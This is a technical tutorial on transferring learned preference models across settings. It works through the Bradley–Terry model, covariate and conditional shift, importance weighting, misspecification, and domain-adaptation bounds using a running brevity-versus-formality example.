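# Transferring learned user preferences to new settings with little feedback

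## What is transferred and what can change

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. A system fits a model to the choices of one user or many, then uses it to rank new options. Chat assistants and recommender systems both use preference learning. Preference transfer is the use of such a model outside the setting where the choices were made. For example, an assistant that has learned from a programmer's reactions to coding answers starts drafting the same person's letters to clients, or a shop with records of film purchases starts recommending books. The source setting is where the system learned the preferences, and the target setting is where it will use them.

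Feedback from the target setting is usually scarce because each judgment takes somebody's time, so it matters how far old choices can replace new ones. Part of the answer comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, which dates from the 1920s, and part from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that learn from one population and have to work on another. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital whose new MRI scanner produces images so different from those of other scanners that existing diagnostic systems perform badly on them. It treats personalization as a case of the same problem, with many people as the source and one person as the target, and mentions spam filters as an early example.

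### Comparisons and reward models

Each data point is a comparison in which a person picks which of two options they prefer in a given situation. It consists of the situation s, the options a and b, and the answer y, which is 1 if the person picks a and 0 if they pick b. For a chat assistant, the situation is the user's request and anything else the system records about the occasion, and the options are two candidate replies.

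People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so a model of their answers has to give probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a score r and assumes that

P(a preferred to b in s) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

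Here, σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it, and the scores have no absolute zero.

In classical uses of the model, such as ranking tennis players, every object has its own score, and a player who has never played has none. A reward model instead learns from comparisons to compute a score from the features of the situation and the option. As Fang and colleagues point out, it can therefore score a pair of replies that nobody has compared. This makes it possible to transfer the scoring function from source to target.

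If a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce those answers. A model that assigns scores is then misspecified, meaning that the class of models considered does not contain the true preference function. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat misspecification as normal for reward models of language.

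Fitting a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the answers people actually gave come out as probable as possible. The standard measure of misfit is the log loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(s, chosen option) − r(s, rejected option)).

If the model gave the chosen option a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks the other option, to which the model gave 0.27, the loss is 1.31. A model that always predicts 0.50 has a loss of 0.69 whichever option the person picks. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons in small steps. Each comparison raises the chosen option's score relative to the other's in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the chosen option, so surprising answers change the parameters most.

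### A running example

Take a user who compares pairs of replies in two settings, coding answers and letters to clients. To keep the arithmetic simple, every pair differs by one unit in exactly one respect, either brevity or formality. Among the coding answers 90% of the pairs differ in brevity and 10% in formality. Among the letters the shares are reversed. The user's true score is linear,

r = (+1) × brevity + (−1) × formality,

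so the user likes short replies and dislikes formal ones, to the same degree and in both settings. Two probabilities follow:

P(briefer reply preferred) = σ(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73

P(more formal reply preferred) = σ(−1) = 1 / (1 + e^(+1)) = 0.27

Suppose the system has 100 coding comparisons. Of the 90 pairs that differ in brevity, the user picks the briefer reply 66 times; of the 10 that differ in formality, the user picks the more formal one 3 times. The weights with the lowest log loss are log(66/24) = 1.01 for brevity and log(3/7) = −0.85 for formality, both close to the true values. One different answer among the 90 would move the brevity weight by about 0.06, while one different answer among the 10 would move the formality weight to −0.41 or −1.39. There is also a 4% chance that all ten answers go against the more formal reply, in which case the best-fitting weight is minus infinity.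 Fang and colleagues describe the same problem for a competitor who beats every opponent; the usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. A poor estimate of the formality weight does little harm for coding answers, but it matters more for the letters, where nine pairs out of ten depend on it.

Real options differ in many ways at once, which makes the problem harder. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) fits models of the same linear form, but starts from 4,096 features that a language model computes from the text. It stresses that a choice between two such options leaves open which of the differences the person cared about. The same difficulty arises in the two-feature example if every coding pair sets a brief, casual answer against a long, formal one. The comparisons then fix only the gap between the two weights, at 2, so (+1, −1), (+2, 0) and (0, −2) all fit equally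 well. For two letters that differ only in formality, the probability of choosing the more formal one under these weights is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.12, respectively. No amount of further coding data of this kind would distinguish the three pairs of weights.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

The probability of seeing a given comparison is a product:

P(s, a, b, y) = P(s, a, b) × P(y | s, a, b).

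P(s, a, b) is the distribution of situations and options, which depends on what people ask for and on whatever produces the candidate replies. P(y | s, a, b) is the probability of the answer given the situation and options, and it depends on the person. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between the preferences an existing data set can measure and the preferences its annotators express. Comparisons in which formality never varies cannot measure a taste for formality, however strong that taste is.

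Under covariate shift, P(s, a, b) differs between source and target, but P(y | s, a, b) stays the same. Under conditional shift, P(y | s, a, b) differs, so the same recorded situation and options get a different probability of each answer. The running example as described above is pure covariate shift, because the shares of the pairs change but the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 do not.

Terminology varies between papers. Kouw and Loog use "concept shift" to mean a change in the answer probabilities alone. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" to mean a change in the features within each class of answer.

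| What changes | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | The user asks for letters instead of code | Covariate |
| Options | The candidate replies now differ mostly in formality | Covariate |
| Mix of users, and the record identifies each user | More of the requests come from lawyers | Covariate |
| Mix of users, and the record does not identify them | The same, with anonymous data | Conditional, if the users' tastes differ |
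| One user's answers | The user comes to like formal replies | Conditional |

Options can change while the users and their requests stay the same. Ackermann and colleagues study assistants trained to maximize a reward model's score. During training, the assistant's replies grow less like the ones annotators compared, and the reward model becomes inaccurate on them. The annotators' answer to any given pair has not changed, so the old comparisons remain usable with importance weights, which express how much more likely an example is in the target setting than in the source setting.

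A change in the mix of users is harder to classify. Suppose 80% of users have a formality weight of −1 and 20% have a weight of +1. In anonymous data, the more formal reply wins 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 36% of the time. If the proportions are reversed in the target setting, it wins 64% of the time, so the majority answer changes even though no user's preferences have. If the recorded situation includes the user's identity, the same change is covariate shift. Fang and colleagues, who describe such populations as mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, report that pairwise answers do not always determine the types of user, so developers who lack the identities may be unable to recover the types from the answers.

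The same reasoning applies to a single person, whose tastes may depend on the task. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants directness in one context and circumspection in another. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember the way a user likes to interact, reviews earlier studies of tone, level of detail and similar choices. In most of those studies, the style people preferred varied with the request, the circumstances and their prior knowledge. Constant weights are therefore a simplification, and they are likely to fail for formality in letters to clients. Whether the move from code to letters counts as covariate or conditional shift depends partly on what the system records. Suppose the user's formality weight is −1 for code and +1 for letters. If the record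 includes the task, P(y | s, a, b) is still one fixed function, with different values for code and letters, and the shift is covariate. A reward model with a single formality weight for all tasks cannot represent this function, so it is misspecified. If the record omits the task, the same recorded pair has a preference probability of 0.27 in the source and 0.73 in the target, and the shift is conditional.

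Both kinds of change often occur together. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) moves models from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and from questions for engineers to questions about cooking. It describes the source and target as differing in style, topic or "implicit preference criteria". Changes in style and topic alter P(s, a, b), while changes in criteria alter P(y | s, a, b). If cooks judge answers by different standards from engineers, a model that handles the new topics perfectly will still rank some answers wrongly.

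### Information from the target setting

How a system can handle a shift depends on whether it has no data, unlabelled examples or a few comparisons from the target setting.

Developers who have no data from the target setting use the reward model unchanged. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines this case, called zero-shot transfer. No example from the target setting is used at any stage of training. In the running example, the developers would not even know that letters differ mainly in formality.

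Unlabelled examples are situations and options without answers. They are often easy to obtain, since a log of requests and replies is enough. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, combine English comparisons with unlabelled prompts and replies in Korean, Thai or Chinese. Such data can be used to estimate P(s, a, b) in the target setting, but not P(y | s, a, b). For example, a user with a formality weight of −1 in letters and a user with a weight of +1 can produce identical unlabelled letters. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to a change in the answer probabilities is impossible without labelled target data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate the proportions of classes, likewise states that the model has to be adjusted for the change in a later phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples.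 Methods that use only unlabelled target data therefore have to assume that the answer probabilities stay the same. Wu and Choudhury make this assumption explicit in their analysis, which uses one true reward function for both settings.

A few comparisons from the target setting provide evidence about P(y | s, a, b). Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, note that domain adaptation is called semi-supervised when at least one target label is available. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for changing preferences, in which a model infers the reward function from a handful of example comparisons in its input, without retraining.

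### Kinds of evidence

Proofs, controlled experiments, constructed tests and field data each establish something different about transfer. A proof shows that a method works whenever its assumptions hold, but it cannot show that they hold for a particular user. Kouw and Loog conclude from this that every adaptive classifier fails in some problem setting. A controlled experiment fixes the source and the target and varies the method, so it can show that one method beats another on those data. How far the result generalises depends on the settings chosen and the measure of success. Karouzos and colleagues, for instance, used an AI judge to score answers to questions, and its agreement with human annotators (62–80%) was comparable to the annotators' agreement with one another (69–77%). In a constructed test, researchers write the user's preferences themselves and so know the right answer. This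 lets them catch specific errors, such as a casual tone in a letter to a client, but not estimate how often real users would encounter them. Field data, such as purchase records, come from people spending their own money or time, but the platform chose what those people saw, and prices, seasons and the people themselves may have changed along with the setting. A live trial that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system removes most of that confusion, but it measures behaviour, which may differ from what the users would say they wanted.

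## Theory: reweighting old comparisons

Under covariate shift, the old answers remain correct, but the source data contain the comparisons in the wrong proportions for the target setting. Importance weighting corrects this by giving some comparisons more weight than others in training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed the method for statistical models in general, and Ackermann and colleagues apply it to reward models.

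### The weighting identity

Let x stand for a situation together with its two options. A model's average loss in the target setting is a sum over every possible x and answer y:

E_T[loss] = Σ P_T(x, y) × loss(x, y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by the source probability P_S(x, y) gives

E_T[loss] = Σ P_S(x, y) × w(x, y) × loss(x, y) = E_S[w × loss], where w(x, y) = P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y).

The ratio w is the importance weight. The last expression is an average over the source setting, so developers can estimate it from comparisons they already have and choose the parameters that minimize it. The identity is exact, so errors come only from finite data or uncertain weights.

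In the running example, pairs that differ in brevity make up 90% of the source and 10% of the target, so their weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Pairs that differ in formality get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A model that has the correct brevity weight of +1 but ignores formality has an average loss of 0.58 on brevity pairs and 0.69 on formality pairs.

Unweighted average over coding answers: 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.59

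Weighted average over coding answers: 0.9 × (1/9) × 0.58 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.69 = 0.68

The weighted figure is the loss the model would have on the letters, although the calculation uses only coding answers.

### Weights for pairs of replies

When an assistant generates the options, the probability of a comparison has four factors: the probability P(s) of the request, the probabilities π(a | s) and π(b | s) that the assistant writes each reply, and the probability of the answer. Ackermann and colleagues consider a case where the requests stay the same and only the assistant changes. The weight is then

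w = [P(s) π_T(a | s) π_T(b | s) P(y | s, a, b)] / [P(s) π_S(a | s) π_S(b | s) P(y | s, a, b)]

= [π_T(a | s) π_T(b | s)] / [π_S(a | s) π_S(b | s)].

A language model assigns a probability to every reply, so developers can compute this weight without collecting new judgments. But they need the old assistant's probabilities for every reply in the data, which Ackermann and colleagues call a limitation of the method.

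The answer probability cancels only because the covariate-shift assumption makes it the same in the source and target settings. Under conditional shift, the weight would also include the factor P_T(y | s, a, b) / P_S(y | s, a, b), which developers cannot estimate without answers from the target setting. If they leave it out, the weighted fit converges on what the user prefers in code, and collecting more coding comparisons does not correct this.

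If the requests change too, P(s) does not cancel, and developers have to estimate a ratio from unlabelled examples. They can, for example, train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. Given equal numbers of each, an example that the classifier assigns to the target with probability q gets the weight q/(1 − q). A formality pair in the running example would have q = 0.9 and a weight of 9. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, call it naive to estimate the two distributions separately first. If the record identifies types of user, the same ratio can correct for a changed mix of users.

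### Overlap and effective sample size

Weighting can only make existing comparisons count for more, so it requires overlap, meaning that any comparison that can occur in the target setting must have a positive probability in the source. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible reply a probability above zero. In practice, that probability may be so small that the reply never appears in the data. The replies in their chatbot experiment run to at most 106 tokens (words or parts of words). If the new assistant is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each token in two replies of that length, the weight of the pair is 1.1 to the power of 212, or about 600 million, so one such comparison could decide the whole fit.

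Moving from code to letters is harder still. No request for code is a request for a letter, so the full records of the two settings do not overlap. The running example has weights of 1/9 and 9 only because it describes each pair by brevity and formality and assumes that nothing else affects the answer.

Even with overlap, unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

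Suppose there are 1,000 coding comparisons: 900 with a weight of 1/9, and 100 formality pairs with a weight of 9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 8,111, or about 123. Most of the information about the letters comes from the 100 formality pairs.

The mean squared weight, here 8.11, also limits the error of an unweighted reward model after a shift. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call its square root the coverage coefficient. They prove that the error in the average reward on the target is at most this coefficient times the root-mean-square error on the source. In the running example, the coefficient is 2.85, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the source allows an error of up to 0.285 on the target. Tang, Chen and He also prove that the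 coefficient is at most the product of two terms, one for the change in requests and one for the change in replies. Developers who can estimate both terms can use them to decide whether to collect comparisons on new requests or on replies from the new assistant.

Ackermann and colleagues give an error bound for the weighted fit itself. Let W be the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R_n the Rademacher complexity of the model class, a measure of how well the class can fit random answers to n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

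target loss of the weighted fit − lowest target loss in the class ≤ 4W R_n + W C √((2/n) ln(2/δ)).

The proof starts from the bound for unweighted data. Weighting can multiply the loss on one comparison and that loss's sensitivity to the scores by up to W, so both terms of the bound grow by that factor. For the usual parametric models, R_n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the weighted fit approaches the best model in the class.

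The bound is very loose as a forecast for a given data set. With W = 9, scores between −1 and +1 (so C = 2.13), 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 1.64, while a model that always predicts 0.50 has a loss of only 0.69. The bound also implies that offsetting a ninefold weight takes 81 times as many comparisons, whereas the effective sample size suggests about eight times as many.

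### When the model class is right

Weighting has these drawbacks even when it brings no benefit. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why it sometimes brings none, and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. For any x, the expected log loss is lowest when the model gives the true probability of each answer. If the model class contains the true preference function, one set of parameters does this for every x. Those parameters minimize the average loss whatever the proportions of the different x, so the unweighted and weighted fits converge on the same values.

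Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result. Maximum likelihood estimation is the statistical name for the unweighted fit. Their error formula uses two Fisher information matrices, each the expected matrix of second derivatives of the log loss at the true parameters. For a reward model that is linear in its features,

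I_S = E_S[p(1 − p) d dᵀ] and I_T = E_T[p(1 − p) d dᵀ],

where d is the vector of feature differences between the two options and p is the true probability that the person prefers the first. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the estimated parameters are after training on the source, and I_T describes how much errors in them raise the target loss. The excess loss of the unweighted fit, meaning its target loss minus that of the true parameters, is of order

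Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ge and colleagues also show that no other method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. Statisticians call such a method minimax optimal.

In the running example p(1 − p) is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 for both kinds of pair, so

I_S = 0.20 × diag(0.9, 0.1)

I_T = 0.20 × diag(0.1, 0.9)

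I_T I_S⁻¹ = diag(1/9, 9).

The trace is 9.11. Without a shift, it would be 2, the number of parameters. By this measure, 1,000 coding comparisons are worth about 1,000 × 2/9.11 = 220 comparisons of letters. This differs from the effective sample size of 123 because that figure describes the precision of a single average, while the trace adds up the errors in two parameters.

Reweighting would not improve on this, because the brevity weight depends only on the brevity pairs and the formality weight only on the formality pairs. Multiplying the loss on all the brevity pairs by 1/9 does not change the best brevity weight, and rescaling the loss on the formality pairs does not change the best formality weight. With the 100 comparisons described earlier, the fitted weights are 1.01 and −0.85 with or without importance weights.

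In other cases, weighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a user likes brevity and formality equally, with a true weight of +1 for each, and developers correctly use one shared weight for both. All 1,000 comparisons then help estimate the same number. The standard error is 0.07 for the unweighted fit and 0.20 for the weighted fit, which would need about eight times as much data to be as precise.

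The unweighted result does not require the source and target inputs to overlap in the usual sense. In a logistic regression example from Ge and colleagues, the source inputs lie on the surface of a sphere and the target inputs lie on the same sphere moved sideways. Practically no target input could occur in the source, so importance weights do not exist, yet the error bound holds. The fit extrapolates along features it has already learned. However, the source must vary in every direction that matters. If every coding pair compares a brief, casual answer with a long, formal one, I_S has no inverse and the bound gives no guarantee.

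The same example shows that features the user is indifferent to can still make the learned scores less accurate. With k features and a move of length r in a direction that has no effect on the answer, the trace is of order k + r². Training on finite data gives such a feature a small weight by accident, and a large move magnifies that weight's effect on the scores. The proof also applies only above a minimum sample size, which in this example is of order k⁴(1 + r⁶). For the 4,096 features in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, that would be more than 10¹⁴ comparisons. Ge and colleagues concede that the threshold may not be tight.

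### When the model class is wrong

A model with one shared weight θ for both features cannot represent the original user, who likes brevity and dislikes formality. In the coding data, the two replies in each comparison differ in one feature, and the reply with more of that feature wins 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 68.5% of the time. The unweighted fit is therefore θ = log(0.685/0.315) = +0.78, which predicts that the user will prefer formal letters. Weighting the comparisons by 1/9 and 9 reverses the proportions and changes the fit to θ = −0.78.

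On the letters, the unweighted model has a loss of 0.91, worse than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 0.50. The weighted model has a loss of 0.62, close to the 0.58 of the true preferences, because it fits the common pairs at the expense of the rarer ones. Where two letters differ in brevity, it gives the briefer one a 0.32 probability of being preferred, while the true probability is 0.73. It would also predict preferences about code poorly, so each new target setting needs its own weighted fit.

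Here the unweighted model converges on +0.78 as the number of coding comparisons grows, so more data cannot correct it. Ge and colleagues confirm that in some misspecified cases the unweighted fit converges on the wrong parameters, while the weighted fit converges on the best ones available. Their error bound for the weighted fit requires the weights to have an upper limit. Their proof that weighting is minimax optimal covers only a specially constructed case, so it is much narrower than the result for correctly specified models.

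The main dispute is therefore whether reward models are correct or misspecified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, while Ackermann and colleagues expect them to be misspecified. Making a model larger helps it represent unusual preferences, but not cyclic ones.

The proof also assumes a fixed number of parameters and ample data, and a more flexible model is further from meeting those conditions. Ge and colleagues describe work on kernel regression, a more flexible method, which found that an unweighted fit with a suitable penalty is optimal if the weights have an upper limit. If only their mean square is finite, a weighted fit that cuts off the largest weights is optimal. This evidence suggests that an unweighted fit is a reasonable default for a large reward model when the shift is moderate. The case for weighting is stronger when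 the model is small or lacks a feature that separates the two settings.

### Partial weights

Developers who suspect misspecification but have little data can apply part of the correction. One method flattens the weights by raising each to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0 the fit is unweighted, and with η = 1 it uses the full weights. Another divides by a mixture of the two distributions instead of the source alone:

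w = P_T / (α P_S + (1 − α) P_T).

This ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.9 caps it at 10. Both methods reduce variance, and both introduce bias because the fit no longer aims exactly at the target. For 1,000 comparisons and the shared-weight model, the trade looks like this:

| Weighting | Brevity pair | Formality pair | Effective sample size | θ with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
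| None (η = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | +0.78 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 360 | 0 |
| Flattened, η = 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.20 | 176 | −0.47 |
| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 0.12 | 5 | 148 | −0.61 |
| Full (η = 1) | 0.11 | 9 | 123 | −0.78 |

At η = 0.5, the brevity pairs and the formality pairs have the same total weight, so the two tastes cancel and the model has no preference. Having no preference is still better for the letters than +0.78. The full weights are riskier in small samples. If only ten of 100 comparisons concern formality, then in about one data set out of ten this user picks the more formal reply in at least five of those ten, and the fully weighted fit gets the sign wrong.

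Ackermann and colleagues weight comparisons almost equally in their language-model experiments. They set α = 0.9 and η = 0.001, so no comparison can have a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Most of the correction must come from slightly lower weights for replies that the new assistant would rarely write. They describe the exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean of the ratios for single tokens, but an exact geometric mean for two replies of 106 tokens each would need an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005. The experiments that improved on standard training therefore used a far milder correction than the identity prescribes, and they are not evidence that full weights would work on long replies.

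The best exponent depends on how wrong the model is, which developers rarely know. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) avoids choosing one by fitting a model at each of several exponents and averaging the results. It computes each model's share of the average from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If the model class is wrong, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mix of the candidates. If the class is right, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves nearly all of the average to the unweighted end of the range. The proofs cover linear regression with a numerical outcome, and extending them to comparisons would take further work.

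### Weighting only what affects the answer

Some of the variation in the weights is unrelated to preferences. Suppose that 10% of coding requests and 90% of letter requests come from a phone, independently of how the replies differ, and that the device has no effect on the user's choice. The device can then be left out of the weights without losing anything, while including it raises their mean square to 8.11 × 8.11 = 65.8 and reduces the effective sample size from 123 to 15.

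*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. The method learns a small set of features from the source answers, estimates the weights from only those features, and then fits the weighted model. The paper's error bound shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−β/(2β+p)) when the weights use all p original features and as n^(−β/(2β+k)) when they use k learned ones, where β measures the smoothness of the functions involved. With β = 1, p = 10 and k = 2, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data with the original features and 16 times as much with the learned ones. On six synthetic and real classification data sets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared.

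These rates hold only if the learned features keep everything that affects the answer. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a learned representation can lose such information, in which case the answer probabilities given the remaining features may differ between source and target. This risk is especially high in preference transfer because the features come from source answers. If formality hardly varies among the coding replies, the method may discard it, even though it determines nine out of ten choices between letters.

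Developers can test whether weighting is likely to matter by fitting the model with and without reweighting the comparisons. If the model class is right, the two fits should differ only by sampling error. In the shared-weight example they are +0.78 and −0.78, with standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.19 for 1,000 comparisons. The model is clearly misspecified, so the developers should add a second weight or use the weighted fit. Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence, because both rely entirely on source answers and would also agree if the user's taste in letters were the opposite of their taste in code.

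## Theory: bounds from aligning the two distributions

Importance weighting fails when the source contains few or no comparisons like those in the target. Another branch of theory keeps the source comparisons unweighted and uses the distance between the two distributions to bound how much worse a model can do on the target than on the source. These bounds hold even when the distributions don't overlap, and they inspired methods that train a model's features so that source and target examples look alike.

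### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the best-known bound of this kind in two papers of 2007 and 2010, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe as the first rigorous treatment of the problem. It concerns rules that pick one option in every comparison. Let H be the class of rules that developers consider, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target comparisons in which rule h picks the wrong option. For every h in H,

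ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The middle term measures how differently the two settings can make a pair of rules disagree:

½ d_HΔH = the largest value, over all h and h′ in H, of |P_S(h and h′ disagree) − P_T(h and h′ disagree)|.

The last term is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target errors that any one rule in the class can reach:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

If λ is large, no rule in the class serves both settings.

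The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that attains λ. Whenever h is wrong about a comparison, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h and h* disagree).

Replacing the target disagreement with the source disagreement costs at most ½ d_HΔH:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_S(h and h* disagree) + ½ d_HΔH.

Whenever two rules disagree, one of them is wrong, so the source disagreement is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound. The first and third steps use the triangle inequality.

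Noisy answers make the bound much looser. In the running example, even a rule that uses the user's true scores fails to predict 27% of the answers in each setting, so noise alone makes λ 0.54. The calculations below therefore count a choice as an error only if it favors the option with the lower true score.

The table applies the bound to the running example, where 90% of coding pairs differ in brevity and 90% of letter pairs differ in formality. With separate weights for the two features, two rules can disagree only about the pairs that differ in formality. They then disagree about 10% of pairs in the source and 90% in the target, so the distance term is 0.8. With one shared weight, the only rules are "more of either feature" and "less of either feature". They disagree about every pair in both settings, so the distance term is 0.

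| Model class and rule | Source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, both signs right | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two weights, formality sign wrong | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One shared weight, positive | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The bound is exact in the second row. It must hold for the worst rule with a given source error, so it overestimates the target error of the rule in the first row. In the third row, the smaller class reduces the distance to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1.

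### What developers can estimate

Source answers are enough to estimate the first term. Unlabelled comparisons from both settings are enough to estimate the second, because ½ d_HΔH equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates of the best classifier for telling source from target. In the running example, the best classifier assigns brevity pairs to code and formality pairs to letters. It misclassifies about 10% of the pairs from each setting, so ½ d_HΔH is about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The classifier has to come from a class matched to H, and if training doesn't find the best one, the estimated distance will be too low.

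The estimate also needs a lot of data if H is rich. Redko and colleagues give the guarantee that, with m unlabelled examples from each setting and probability at least 1 − δ,

true d_HΔH ≤ estimated d_HΔH + 4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For a linear score, it equals the number of features. With the 4,096 features of the earlier language-model example, reducing the margin on ½ d_HΔH to 0.1 would take about 60 million unlabelled comparisons from each setting.

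Estimating λ requires target labels, which the developers lack. Newer theory has not removed this obstacle. In *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Mao (2024) develop tighter measures of distance but keep λ in their bounds, and they note that even the sample version of λ cannot be computed without target labels.

### From the bound to aligned features

A language model can easily distinguish a request for code from a request for a letter. If H contains two rules that agree about all code and disagree about all letters, ½ d_HΔH reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is useless. Many methods therefore base the rule on learned features instead of the full text. They look for an invariant representation, meaning features that have the same distribution in source and target, together with a rule on those features that has low source error. This reduces the first two terms of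 the bound but does not account for λ.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) proves that moving from inputs to features can only lower the distance or leave it unchanged, and can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. Both results hold because every rule based on the features is also a rule based on the inputs.

The running example has two aligned features, only one of which works. The first is the difference in brevity plus the difference in formality. If the options appear in random order, this sum is +1 or −1 equally often in both settings, so it is perfectly aligned, and it amounts to the shared-weight model with λ = 1. The second is the difference in brevity minus the difference in formality. It is also aligned, and it is the user's true score difference, so λ = 0. The coding answers fit the second feature better, but only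 because of the 10% of pairs that differ in formality. With enough of those pairs, alignment would succeed here.

### A version for reward models

Wu and Choudhury state a bound for reward models to motivate DIAL, their method for aligning the features of replies in two settings. They define the error of a reward model r as the average of σ(r(loser) − r(winner)), where the winner is the reply with the higher true reward. Their theorem is

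target error ≤ source error + 2K × ¼ × W₁.

K is the Lipschitz constant of r, the most that a score can change per unit of distance between two replies. The factor 2 comes from the two replies in each comparison, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic function. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that source examples (each a request with one reply) would have to move to reproduce the target distribution. For instance, if K = 1 and W₁ = 0.2, the target error could exceed the source error by at most 0.1.

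The theorem has no λ because Wu and Choudhury assume one true reward function for both settings. Ben-David and colleagues needed h* as a stand-in for the unknown answers. Under Wu and Choudhury's assumption, one can try to relate the model's errors in the two settings directly, but this requires the error to change smoothly from one comparison to the next. Wu and Choudhury's proof in Appendix B does not establish that smoothness, and the theorem does not hold as stated.

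The running example is enough to break it. Suppose the record describes replies only as brief or long and casual or formal, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the replies in both settings. Only the pairing differs: coding pairs mostly differ in brevity and letter pairs mostly in formality. The distributions of single replies are identical, so W₁ = 0, and the theorem implies that no reward model does worse on letters than on code. But a model that scores replies by brevity plus formality has these errors:

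Code: 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.32

Letters: 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.68

The mistake is to treat a reply's expected error, averaged over the replies it might be compared with, as the same function in both settings. In code, a brief, formal reply is mostly compared with long, formal ones, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. In letters, it is mostly compared with brief, casual ones, and the model ranks those pairs wrongly, so its expected error is higher.

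Measuring the distance between whole comparisons would fix that step but leave another problem. The proof shows that σ(r(first) − r(second)) changes smoothly, and then lists the loser first in every comparison. Which reply is the loser depends on the true reward, and it switches abruptly where two replies tie. Suppose a user cares only about brevity, and every comparison pairs a formal reply with a casual one. The formal reply is briefer by 0.01 in code, and the casual reply is briefer by 0.01 in letters. Each reply has to move only 0.01 to turn one setting into the other, so with K = 1 the theorem would allow the error to rise by at most 0.01. But the error of a model that gives one point for formality rises from 0.27 in code to 0.73 in letters, so a Lipschitz reward model is not sufficient for the bound to hold.

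The bound can be repaired with a further assumption. If the true reward is also Lipschitz, with constant K_f, and the error is measured against noisy Bradley–Terry answers, then replies that nearly tie win about half the time each and the switch does no harm. The result is

target error ≤ source error + ¼ (K + K_f) × W₁,

where W₁ is now the distance between whole comparisons, counting the movement of both replies.

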